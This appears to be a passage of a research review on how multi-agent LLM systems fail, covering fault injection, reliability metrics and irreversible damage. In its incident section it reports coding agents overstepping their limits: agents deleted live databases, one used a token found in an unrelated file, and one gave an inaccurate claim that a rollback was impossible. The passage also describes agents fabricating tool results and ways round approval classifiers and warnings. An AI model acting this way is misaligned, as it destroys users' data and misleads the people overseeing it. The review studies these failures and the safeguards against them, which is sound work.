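That explanation suggests that having more than one version of the work matters more than hierarchy itself. In the linear systems, the faulty agent wrote the code, and the agents after it had only that code to work with. In one of the hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was one of two debaters, and a judge heard both. The gap may also have been wider because one linear and one flat system did only programming, the most sensitive task.

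Zhou and colleagues got a different ranking when they disturbed messages instead of agents. Flat groups succeeded in 53.0% of runs with a fault, sequential groups in 3.3% and hierarchical groups in 3.2%. Nearly all of the difference came from one step, in which an agent passes its evidence to the agent that verifies it or makes the decision. When that message never arrived, flat groups had a success rate about 67 percentage points higher than the others. When a fault hit an earlier request or a tool's reply, the structures differed by less than one percentage point. The overall gap therefore depends heavily on how many faults the researchers injected at that step.

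The rankings are compatible if resilience depends on whether correct information can still reach the deciding agent by another path. The judge in a debate has such a path when one debater is faulty, but an agent at the top of a hierarchy has none if a single message carries all the evidence. In matched runs, switching to a flat structure also fixed more of the failures (19 to 27%) than switching to a different language model (at most 4.5%).

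### What a 17-fold amplification means

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) reports that groups of independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for groups with a coordinator. These figures are not failure rates.

One study compared five agent-system designs in 260 configurations, using 2025 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that included financial analysis, web research and programming. Independent agents work alone, and a final step combines their results without checking them. Decentralized agents debate with one another. Centralized agents report to a coordinator. Hybrid groups also have a coordinator but allow some direct contact between the workers.

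| Design | Success | Turns per task | Error amplification in traces | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 | 1.03 |

*Averages from Kim and colleagues, with the last column calculated from their success rates.*

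The amplification factor is an estimate of how far errors multiply during a run, based on an analysis of the tokens in the agents' records. It can't be a ratio of failure rates, because the single agent failed 53.4% of the time and 17.2 times that would be more than 900%. Even if single agents rarely failed, the ratio could not reach 17 in groups of three or four, the size used in most of the tests. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if n agents work on independent subtasks and any surviving error spoils the result, the group fails at most n times as often as one agent.

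Groups of independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and centralized groups failed about as often as a single agent. The amplification factor does not count errors in the final answer. Groups whose agents checked one another's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, on average, although their amplification factors ranged from 4.4 to 7.8. Independent groups, which had no such checks, made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent.

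The factor also added little to the statistical model that Kim and colleagues used to predict success, where it had no significant effect by itself once they had accounted for measures such as efficiency. They assigned each design one value for all six benchmarks, so the factor can't show whether errors spread more in one kind of task than in another. The figures support the claim that mistakes pass through more easily when nobody checks them, but they don't show that using independent agents makes failure 17 times as likely.

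### Failures that do not come from spreading

Many groups of agents fail for reasons other than one agent passing a mistake to another. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 records of runs from seven systems and sorted the failures into 14 types. Human experts developed the types on 150 records, with high agreement (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). OpenAI's o1 model labelled the rest, and its kappa with the experts was 0.77.

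About 44% of the failures came from system design problems, such as agents repeating finished steps or losing the conversation history. Another 32% came from misalignment between agents, such as a conversation restarting for no reason. The remaining 24% were verification failures. Only the misalignment class directly concerns how agents interact, although poor verification also lets errors through.

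*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of each of the last two classes, both involving agents that estimate the probability of future events. In one pipeline, the later agents never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the last agent gave a confident estimate. In another group, one agent had the right view, but criticism from the others suppressed it.

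The shares are approximate. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models can disagree about the detailed cause of a failure even when they judge the same run by the same definitions. The number of expert-labelled records matters less for the broad classes. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined a separate collection of 3,211 failed runs and found every broad category in samples of 50 runs, though finding nearly all the rare types took about 2,000 runs.

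The classes may also fit some newer systems poorly. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that they were based on systems whose agents share a coordinator and a workspace. When agents work for different people and keep private information, some of the 14 types can't occur and new ones appear. For example, an agent that faithfully serves one person may be failing another.

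### When a second agent is worth its cost

A reviewer lowers the error rate if it fixes more errors than it introduces. Suppose a reviewer fixes 60% of wrong answers but turns 5% of right answers into wrong ones. If the first agent is wrong 20% of the time, review lowers the error rate to 12%, but if the first agent is wrong only 4% of the time, review raises it to 6.4%. The break-even point is an initial error rate of about 8%.

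Groups stopped helping much sooner in the tests by Kim and colleagues, once a single agent succeeded about 45% of the time. Groups and single agents had the same total token budget, so messages between agents left fewer tokens for the task. With a larger budget, groups might still be useful when a single agent succeeds more often than that.

The effect varied widely around the average, depending on the task. In financial analysis, a coordinated group of agents raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%, because its members could study company filings, news and operations separately. In a crafting game, the same design lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%. Each action in the game changes the materials available for the next, so dividing it among agents added messages but gave them no work they could do independently.

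Checking helped in other systems too. In an experiment by Cemri and colleagues, adding a verification step improved task success by 15.6%. Huang and colleagues recovered up to 96.4% of the performance lost to a faulty agent by telling agents to challenge what they received and adding an inspector to correct messages. Xie and colleagues built a message filter that traces claims to their origin, and it kept planted errors from taking hold in at least 89% of runs. A system's own mistakes may be harder to catch than planted ones, because the checking agent may be prone to the same ones.

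Checkers also need their own access to the evidence. Zhou and colleagues could restore missing or damaged evidence only while the group could still reach it by a path the fault had not affected.

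## Single actions that cause irreversible damage

An agent can usually recover from losing a message by asking for it again, but it can't restore a database after deleting the only copy. A success rate counts each error as one failed run, so it is a poor measure of harm, which depends on how much damage failures do as well as how often they happen.

### Why the rarer failure can cost more

The *expected loss* per run is the probability of a failure multiplied by the damage it does. Suppose agent A fails in 5% of runs and each failure does 1 unit of damage, perhaps an hour of somebody's time. Agent B fails in only 0.1% of runs, but each failure does 1,000 units of damage.

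| | Failure rate | Cost per failure | Expected loss per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 5% | 1 | 0.05 |
| Agent B | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 |
| Agent B, failing a tenth as often | 0.01% | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Agent B, with a good backup | 0.1% | 10 | 0.01 |

Agent B succeeds more often than agent A but does 20 times as much damage on average. If agent B's failures were ten times rarer, its expected damage would still be twice agent A's. A backup that limits the damage from each failure would make agent B the safer of the two.

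A short test would probably miss agent B's failures. In 100 runs, agent A fails about five times, while agent B has a 90% chance of not failing at all. Expected loss can also understate the danger, since a small company may survive a thousand losses of 1 spread over several years but not a single loss of 1,000.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and customer records. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, a coding agent deleted its live database. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the chain of events a day later:

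1. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in *staging*, a separate environment for testing, when it met a credential that didn't match.
2. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to solve the problem by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.
3. It searched for an access token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete volumes.
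4. It sent one deletion request, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live data.
5. The volume's backups were stored on the volume itself, so they disappeared too. The latest backup Crane could still restore was three months old.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, rental firms had customers arriving whose bookings they could no longer see. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

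*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab for Railway, confirms the later steps. An agent used a token from the customer's machine, the token gave access to the whole account, and the deletion ran immediately with no way to undo it. If a person had made the same deletion in Railway's dashboard, it would have waited 48 hours. Crane remains the main source for the earlier steps, which took place on PocketOS's side.

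The two accounts differ on tokens and backups. Crane wrote that Railway offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab says it did, but admits the process for creating a token didn't make the choice clear. He also says the deletion made the customer's backups look unavailable, but Railway kept further copies at another site in case of disaster.

Crane wrote his post before anyone had recovered the data, so retellings based on it alone make the loss look permanent. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane and Railway's chief executive both confirmed the restoration. It took 30 minutes once the chief executive became involved on Sunday, which was too late to help the rental firms on Saturday. According to Abdelwahab, PocketOS got all its data back.

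Backups that share a volume with the original are open to common-cause failure, since a single request can delete both.

### Why the confession is weak evidence

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it gave a reply that many reports called a confession. According to the reply, the agent had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules in its instructions.

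The model generated this answer from its context, which probably contained the rules, the deletion request and a demand for an explanation. Given that text, it was likely to produce a list of broken rules, whatever had caused the deletion. The model can attend to its earlier output, but its explanation may not match the computation that produced the request.

The guess about scope is therefore a plausible reconstruction, not an observed step in the failure. A log of the agent's tool calls would be better evidence because it could show whether the agent looked up which environment the volume belonged to, although it couldn't show why the agent went ahead.

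### Three other reported losses

The Replit deletion of July 2025 was reversible, although Rabanser and colleagues cite it as a case of irreversible harm. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was testing the AI agent of Replit, a platform for building software. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted live records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during a freeze on all changes. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, the development version and the live product shared one database, which he had not expected. The agent wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data.

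In July 2026, a developer gave Claude Opus 5 direct access to the live database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) describes how the agent wiped it with a command from Prisma, a tool that manages changes to a database's structure. The command, "migrate diff", can use a disposable *shadow database*, which Prisma empties and then rebuilds from saved instructions. The agent gave the address of the live database as the shadow database. All 22 tables lost their data, and two were not rebuilt because the saved instructions were out of date. The name "migrate diff" doesn't suggest deletion, so a person asked to approve the command might easily have agreed.

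The evidence that an AI agent was involved is weakest for the Swedish season of the reality show *The Challenge*, whose finished edit disappeared before its planned premiere on 22 November 2026. According to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that the production company had let an AI agent onto its server and the agent had deleted the season. The broadcaster, TV4, later blamed human error, "not AI". Digital Trends' *A TV show's entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the backup system also failed. The raw footage survived, but editors have to cut the season again.

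| Case | Evidence that an agent did it | What happened to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | User's report, confirmed by Replit's chief executive | Recovered |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Founder's report, confirmed by the cloud provider | Restored two days later |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | One developer's report | Partly restored from backups, partly rebuilt |
| *The Challenge*, October 2026 | Anonymous sources, denied by the broadcaster | Edit lost, raw footage kept |

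In the three software cases, an agent doing development work could reach live data, and one mistaken operation was enough to destroy it. Written prohibitions didn't prevent the damage at PocketOS or Replit. In all four cases, how much was permanently lost depended mainly on which copies survived.

Such cases can't show how often agents destroy data, because people publish dramatic losses but seldom publish uneventful runs. The number of reports can also mislead. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) lists three reports of the Opus 5 case, but all three appear to come from one Reddit user's account. The people who explain accidents may also have a stake in the explanation. Crane had contacted lawyers, and Railway was defending its service. A confirmed case is still enough to show that a particular safeguard was missing.

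### Limits that hold whatever the model does

Narrow permissions block a harmful request even if the agent sends it. A token that worked only in staging would probably not have let the agent delete PocketOS's live volume. The extra work is mostly setup and maintenance, because somebody has to determine what each task needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* likewise describes sandboxes, which confine an agent to an isolated environment, as safe but needing configuration for each new ability.

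*Separate environments* keep experiments away from live data. Replit introduced automatic separation after the Lemkin case, and according to its current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to a development database. Separation fails if live credentials are left in the development environment, as they were at PocketOS.

*Delayed deletion* makes a deletion reversible for a limited time. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to deletion requests from software and to the deletion of backups. The delay covers only deletions made through Railway's own system. In a Railway forum thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer who had lost data through a command run inside the database asked for the same recovery help PocketOS had received. A reply explained that the two situations were very different because PocketOS's agent had deleted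 the volume itself.

Toolmakers can also remove dangerous commands. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) argues that warnings fail with agents because they often name the option that overrides them. An agent trying to make a command succeed then adds that option. Prisma 8, the product Madden is promoting, has no reset command, needs no shadow database, and won't change a database that isn't in the expected state. Madden concedes that no tool can stop an agent with live credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

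*Isolated backups* are the last protection, and they have to be inaccessible to the agent whatever credentials it finds. Any changes made since the last backup are still lost, so more frequent backups reduce the damage but need more storage. Operators also have to practise restoring them, since a backup can stop working without anyone noticing until it is needed.

The evidence for these measures comes mostly from how they work and from accidents in which they were present or missing. The clearest success is PocketOS's recovery, which apparently depended on copies that the agent's request could not destroy. Neither Abdelwahab nor Madden reports how many accidents the new safeguards have prevented.

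### Asking a person first

Crane wants software to require confirmation for every destructive action, in a form an agent can't complete by itself. But people who have to confirm many actions may stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove inattention.

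Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each coding session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Auto mode replaces most of these requests with a *classifier*, a model that judges an action before the software executes it. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both the classifier and a tester would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and the testers' own systems were not at risk. People guarding their own data might do better, though the decline during a session suggests their attention would fade too.

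In an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in real work, the classifier missed 17%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. The classifier also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. If an agent took 100,000 actions and ten were dangerous, a classifier with these rates would stop about eight of the ten and block about 400 harmless ones.

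Harder cases can produce far more misses. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test on 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios. The miss rate was 81%, partly because file edits can bypass the classifier.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Among business customers, auto-mode users completed about 25% more code changes. Neither comparison was randomized, so differences between the users who chose each mode may partly explain the gaps.

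The value of a confirmation request depends on how likely the person is to notice a problem. It is worth the interruption if

p × q × L > c

where p is the probability that the action is harmful, q is the probability that the person catches it, L is the damage, and c is the cost of interrupting. Suppose an interruption costs five minutes and a wrong deletion costs 200 hours of work. With a perfectly attentive person, the agent should ask whenever p exceeds about 0.04%. With the testers' q of 13.6%, the threshold rises to 0.3%. Each unnecessary request may also lower q for the next one.

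Asking users to approve larger decisions, rather than each action, may help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may not be reading plans more carefully, since a plan gives them more to disagree with, but they don't approve everything by habit.

### Stopping in a usable state

When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops the agent and hands control to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

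Anthropic's figures measure how well an external check stops an agent, not how often agents stop by themselves when they should. The accidents suggest that agents sometimes stop too late. In the Opus 5 case, the agent stopped and reported the damage only after the tables were empty. Attempts at repair can do more harm. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that wiped a user's home directory while trying to undo an error. A fair measurement needs both tasks where the agent should stop and similar tasks where it should continue, because an agent that always stops would score perfectly on the first kind.

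Stopping can cause harm if the agent is halfway through a change. If an agent takes a shop's website offline for maintenance and then stops, the shop stays closed. If an agent deletes an old customer list before it has finished copying the list, only a partial copy remains.

Databases deal with this problem through *transactions*, groups of changes that either all take effect or all fail. Madden describes a similar precaution in Prisma 8, where a migration (a planned change to a database's structure) checks each step and stops without changing the database if a check fails. When rerun, it skips any step whose result is already in place, so an agent can stop and restart without applying the same change twice.

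No single transaction covers both a bank and an airline, so the order of steps matters more in tasks that involve several organizations. An agent that puts a seat on hold before charging the customer's card can stop after the hold without costing anyone money, because the hold will expire. In a sensible design, the irreversible step comes as late as possible, after the agent has checked everything that step depends on.

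Whoever takes over needs to know which steps the agent completed, which it left unfinished, and which can still be undone. This information should come from logs and checks of the affected systems, not from the model's account. Lemkin would have given up recoverable data if he had relied on the agent's claim that a rollback would not work.

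## How failure behaviour is tested and measured

Operators who wait for accidents learn about failures too late, and Zhou and colleagues point out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by watching a live system. Fault-injection testers instead cause the fault on purpose, somewhere the damage doesn't matter, and compare how the system behaves with and without it.

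### Designing the test

The tester first chooses a fault, where and when it occurs, and how often. For agents, the connection to the tools is a convenient place to inject faults, because a small program there can alter replies without changing the agent. MCP-Injector, built by Iannillo and colleagues, reads each tool call, checks whether to inject a fault, changes or withholds the reply if so, and logs what it did. *ToolMisuseBench* (2026) can trigger a fault on a particular tool, on the nth call, on certain arguments, or at random from a fixed seed, so that other testers can repeat the run.

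The tester also has to decide how long the fault lasts. A *transient* fault affects one call, an *intermittent* fault comes and goes, and a *permanent* fault continues until somebody repairs it. An agent can overcome a transient fault by retrying, but not a permanent one.

The next step is to run the agent without the fault, as a control. Agents fail even when nothing is broken, and the same agent may succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next, so each task needs several control runs. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) ran each of 218 tasks 8 to 13 times on an intact model and 15 to 25 times with two flipped bits in one weight.

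Iannillo and colleagues used two controls, one without MCP-Injector and one with it connected but injecting nothing. In 27 of the 450 runs with faults switched on, agents gave plausible answers without using the tools properly, for instance by converting units from memory. Agents did the same in 21 of the 450 runs in the second control, so it would be wrong to conclude that this was a way of coping with broken tools.

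Testers should also check that the faults occurred. No fault occurred in about 12% of the runs with faults switched on, in some cases because the agent made no tool calls. Excluding these runs raised the measured loss of quality from 60% to 67%.

The tester then sorts the outcomes:

- *Masked*: the result is as good as in the clean runs.
- *Degraded*: the result is worse but still usable.
- *Corrupted*: the result is wrong and nothing warns the user.
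- *Stopped*: the system gives no result, or reports that it can't finish.

Finally, the tester repeats the test at several fault rates and plots performance against the fault rate. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) raises the chance of a fault at each tool step from 0 to 50% in ten-point increments. Because the rate applies to each step, longer tasks meet more faults. At a rate of 10%, a task with 3 tool steps has a 27% chance of at least one fault, and a task with 20 has an 88% chance. A curve that pools short and long tasks therefore reflects both how well the agent tolerates faults and how many it met.

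### Equal averages, different failures

Two hypothetical systems show why the whole curve matters.

| Fault rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Average with faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| System B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 15 | 15 | 60 |

*Percentage of tasks completed.*

Both systems lose 30 points on average. System A degrades gracefully, while system B tolerates faults perfectly up to a threshold and then collapses. A test that stopped at 30% would make B look much better than A.

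Two systems can also fail differently at the same fault rate. Suppose two agents process invoices in batches of 100 and get 70% of them right on average. One makes 30 mistakes in every batch, while the other gets 70% of the batches entirely right and the rest entirely wrong. If a quick check can spot a ruined batch, the second agent is easier to work with, because the operator can discard that batch and trust the others. If the invoices go out unchecked, some customers get only wrong bills. Testers should therefore report the average result, the spread across runs and the worst results.

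### Faults in an agent's tools

Iannillo and colleagues tested two open models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, on 25 tasks in three agent frameworks. They introduced faults in the same proportions as in their collection of failure reports. A language model scored task completion, and the average score fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. The loss was 19% on a unit-conversion task and 97% on one that used live data about games. The larger model did not keep a larger share of its fault-free score, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate advantage.

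In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) separately varied whether a faulty tool returned an error message or silently returned a wrong result, and whether it did so once or permanently. The fault hit whichever of several equivalent tools the agent chose first, so no agent could avoid it by luck. On tasks with no alternative tool, the right response to a permanent fault was to stop.

| Model | No fault | Error message, once | Error message, permanent | Wrong result, once | Wrong result, permanent |
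|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77% | 49% | 27% | 6% | 6% |
| Same, warned about failures | 76% | 76% | 40% | 28% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71% | 60% | 30% | 7% | 9% |
| Same, warned about failures | 69% | 65% | 43% | 43% | 34% |

*Task success of two models in tests by Zhu and colleagues.*

Silent wrong results did by far the most harm, even when they occurred only once and a second call would have returned the right answer. A warning in the prompt raised Gemini's success from 7% to 43% when the wrong result occurred once, so the model could detect many of these errors but usually didn't check for them without the warning. Even Gemini still failed more than half of the tasks with wrong results after the warning, so Zhu and colleagues' conclusion that prompting does not solve the problem holds for the warning they tried.

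Agents handle changes in a tool's output format more easily than some other faults. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 1,106 tasks that could still be solved despite faults of five kinds. GPT-5.4 solved 73% of the tasks in which a tool returned the right value in an unexpected form, but only 28% of those in which the agent's request was lost or altered on its way to the tool. The best of twelve models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51% overall. These success rates were measured with faults present, so the ranking partly reflects how well the models do the tasks without faults.

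The right remedy also depends on the fault. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's run with real tools, then reruns it with one tool reply altered. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's success on some timeout faults from 30% to 100%. When a tool returned out-of-date values, success stayed at 30% to 40% whatever the remedy, presumably because a retry returns the same old value.

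*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes invented results even when the tool's error message was in their context.

### Whether the agent had evidence of the fault

An agent that passes on a false result may have ignored evidence against it, or may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. In one test, an airline's tool reports that it has changed a booking when it hasn't. The agent can discover this by reading the booking again.

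The agent relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs (72%). It had already seen the unchanged booking in 17 of those runs, saw it only afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57. The 72% rate measures how often the false report spread, but only the 17 runs are evidence that an agent disregarded a contradiction.

Whether agents checked the report depended on the model and on small details of the interface. GPT-5.6 Luna always read the booking before relying on the report, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro never read it. Agents accepted the false report in 76 of 115 runs, and in all 115 when the researchers removed a cue to read the booking again.

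In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer stood by the false report at the end. A test of only the agent's final position would count these runs as recoveries, although a customer may already have acted on what the agent told them.

### Measures of reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on tasks from GAIA and τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran each task five times and measured the models' consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

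*Outcome consistency* is

C = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

where p is the agent's success rate on one task. A task solved in half its runs scores 0, one solved in 90% scores 0.64, and one that always ends the same way scores 1, even if the agent always fails it. An agent whose success rate rises from 10% to 70% on every task therefore becomes less consistent, falling from 0.64 to 0.16.

Using five runs per task also makes agents look more consistent than they are. Five runs can't split evenly between success and failure, so no task can score exactly 0. A task with a true success rate of one half should score 0, but it scores 0.2 on average.

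Other consistency measures compare an agent's actions and costs from run to run. The agents tested tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but carried them out in different orders.

*Fault robustness* is the ratio of an agent's accuracy with faults to its accuracy without them, capped at 1. A weak agent can score higher than a strong one. An agent whose accuracy drops from 20% to 18% scores 0.9, while one that drops from 90% to 72% scores 0.8 but still completes four times as many tasks. Rabanser and colleagues use the same ratio for changed data formats and reworded instructions.

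With faults injected at a probability of 0.2, most models scored close to the maximum, which seems to contradict the 60% loss that Iannillo and colleagues found. The kind of fault probably explains much of the difference. If each call fails independently with probability 0.2, three attempts all fail less than 1% of the time. But 91% of the faults in Iannillo and colleagues' mix were permanent, which retrying does not fix. Rewording the instructions, which should make no difference, separated the models more clearly than tool faults did.

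For *predictability*, the agent rates its own confidence after each task. It is well *calibrated* if, for example, it succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it claims 80% confidence. *Discrimination* measures whether it is more confident when it has succeeded than when it has failed. An agent that claims 80% confidence every time and succeeds 80% of the time has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help a user decide which results to check. The *Brier score* reflects both properties:

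1 − average of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent in the example scores 0.84. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

To measure safety, a language model checked the agents' records for rule violations and rated how severe each one was. The newest models broke fewer rules, and the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds.

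The main finding is that the average of consistency, robustness and predictability rose only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much faster. The average improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Part of the gap with accuracy comes from the measures themselves, because fault robustness was already near its maximum and consistency falls when an agent starts solving tasks it used to fail every time. The finding is good evidence that newer models still give different outcomes on repeated attempts, but it doesn't show that they are hardly more useful to someone who needs a task done correctly every time.

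### Succeeding every time

A measure called pass^k is closer to what such a user needs. It is the probability that k separate runs of the same task all succeed:

pass^k = average over tasks of pᵏ

The similar-looking pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, so it rises with k while pass^k falls.

Two agents with the same accuracy can have different pass^k scores. Suppose one agent always solves half of its tasks and solves the other half 50% of the time. Its accuracy is 75%, and its pass^4 is the average of 1 and 0.5⁴, or 53%. An agent that solves each task 75% of the time has the same accuracy, but its pass^4 is 0.75⁴, or 32%.

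If p is an agent's success rate on a task, the average of pᵏ across tasks is never below the k-th power of the average p. For k = 2, the difference is the variance of p across tasks, which can't be negative. For larger k, the curve of pᵏ bends upwards, so the average of points on the curve can't fall below it. The average of pᵏ equals the k-th power of the average only if the agent has the same success rate on every task. An agent that always solves three quarters of its tasks and never solves the rest has an accuracy of 75% and a pass^4 (the average of p⁴) of 75% too, and its users can learn which tasks to give it.

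To estimate pass^k, a tester needs at least k runs of each task. If four of five runs succeed, 6 of the 10 possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

Outcome consistency follows from accuracy and pass^2, because (2p − 1)² equals 1 − 4(p − p²):

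C = 1 − 4 × (accuracy − pass^2)

Reporting accuracy and pass^2 separately therefore gives the same information and also tells the reader whether a consistent agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails.

### Finding the first wrong step

Developers can't tell from a success rate where a run went wrong. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent runs as correct, neutral or wrong. Once an agent made a mistake, later steps that depended on it also counted as wrong until the agent corrected it. Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps.

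Fan and colleagues then asked 20 language models to label the same steps. The best, Gemini 3 Flash with thinking, matched the experts on 81.6% of steps, but it identified the first wrong step, or correctly found no errors, in only 65.8% of runs. The two strongest models that the researchers examined in detail, one closed and one open, called steps correct too often and had particular trouble with neutral steps, such as a reasonable search that finds nothing.

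The experts could see labels from three other models as they worked, which may have influenced them. When a separate group relabelled 100 runs without seeing the models' labels, they agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps, so any influence was probably modest.

Even when the fault is known, automated judges often fail to identify the step at which an agent first relied on it. In a study by He and colleagues, which used injected faults, the best judge found the exact step in 51% of the relevant runs. Human reviewers who located the step agreed on it in 84 of 86 cases. The judges also confused the presence of a fault with its effect. One flagged 16 of 30 runs in which the agent encountered a fault but did not rely on it, compared with 8 of 39 runs with no fault.

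Poorly designed tests can hide these weaknesses. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tests how well a judge can find injected faults from logs. It removes all marks of the injection, since a judge could otherwise read the answer from the log. It also requires each fault to leave a trace that distinguishes the run from a clean one. This requirement makes the scoring fair but excludes the faults that are hardest to find.

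Developers can use such judges to choose which runs a person should read first. Statistics about where errors begin are less reliable when a model located the errors.

### Failures too rare to observe

If an agent fails in a fraction q of runs, it completes n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on q is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance, which is approximately

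q = 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs without a failure, and ruling out 0.01% takes about 30,000.

The runs also have to be independent and resemble the agent's real work. If the 300 runs are 30 tasks repeated ten times, and each task always ends the same way, the test contains only 30 independent observations. The upper limit is then almost 10%.

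Pan and colleagues recommend accelerated testing, which engineers use to provoke rare failures in other machines. The method relies on splitting the failure rate into two factors:

failure rate = (how often the trigger occurs) × (how often the agent then fails)

Suppose an agent encounters a credential mismatch, as happened before the PocketOS deletion, in one task out of a thousand. A tester can create the mismatch in every run. If 300 such runs produce no harmful action, the chance of a harmful action after a mismatch is below about 1%, so this trigger causes failures in fewer than about one in 100,000 tasks. It would take about 300,000 ordinary runs to establish the same limit.

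The calculation depends on how often the trigger occurs in real use, and Pan and colleagues note that operators rarely record the task-hours or tool calls needed to work this out. It also leaves out triggers that the tester didn't think of. Results from any method apply only to the version of the system that was tested, so Pan and colleagues advise testers to repeat the affected tests whenever the model, prompt, tools or workflow change.

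### Differences between tests and real use

Injected faults may not resemble the ones an agent will meet in use. Iannillo and colleagues call their mix of faults a stress test because problem reports overrepresent persistent faults. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults they injected were transient or intermittent, too few to show how agents handle brief disturbances. They also injected no truncated replies. Users can cause problems too, and *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates noise from users from noise in tools.

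Most tests inject one fault at a time or keep faults from occurring together. Zhu and colleagues prevent equivalent tools from failing together, so that the agent has an alternative whenever the task offers one. In a real outage, equivalent tools may depend on the same server and fail at once. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* cites a ReliabilityBench experiment with combined stresses, in which an agent designed to reflect on its mistakes was less robust than a simpler one. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since Mazumder and Lia's 12 fault types make 66 pairs even before a tester varies when each fault occurs.

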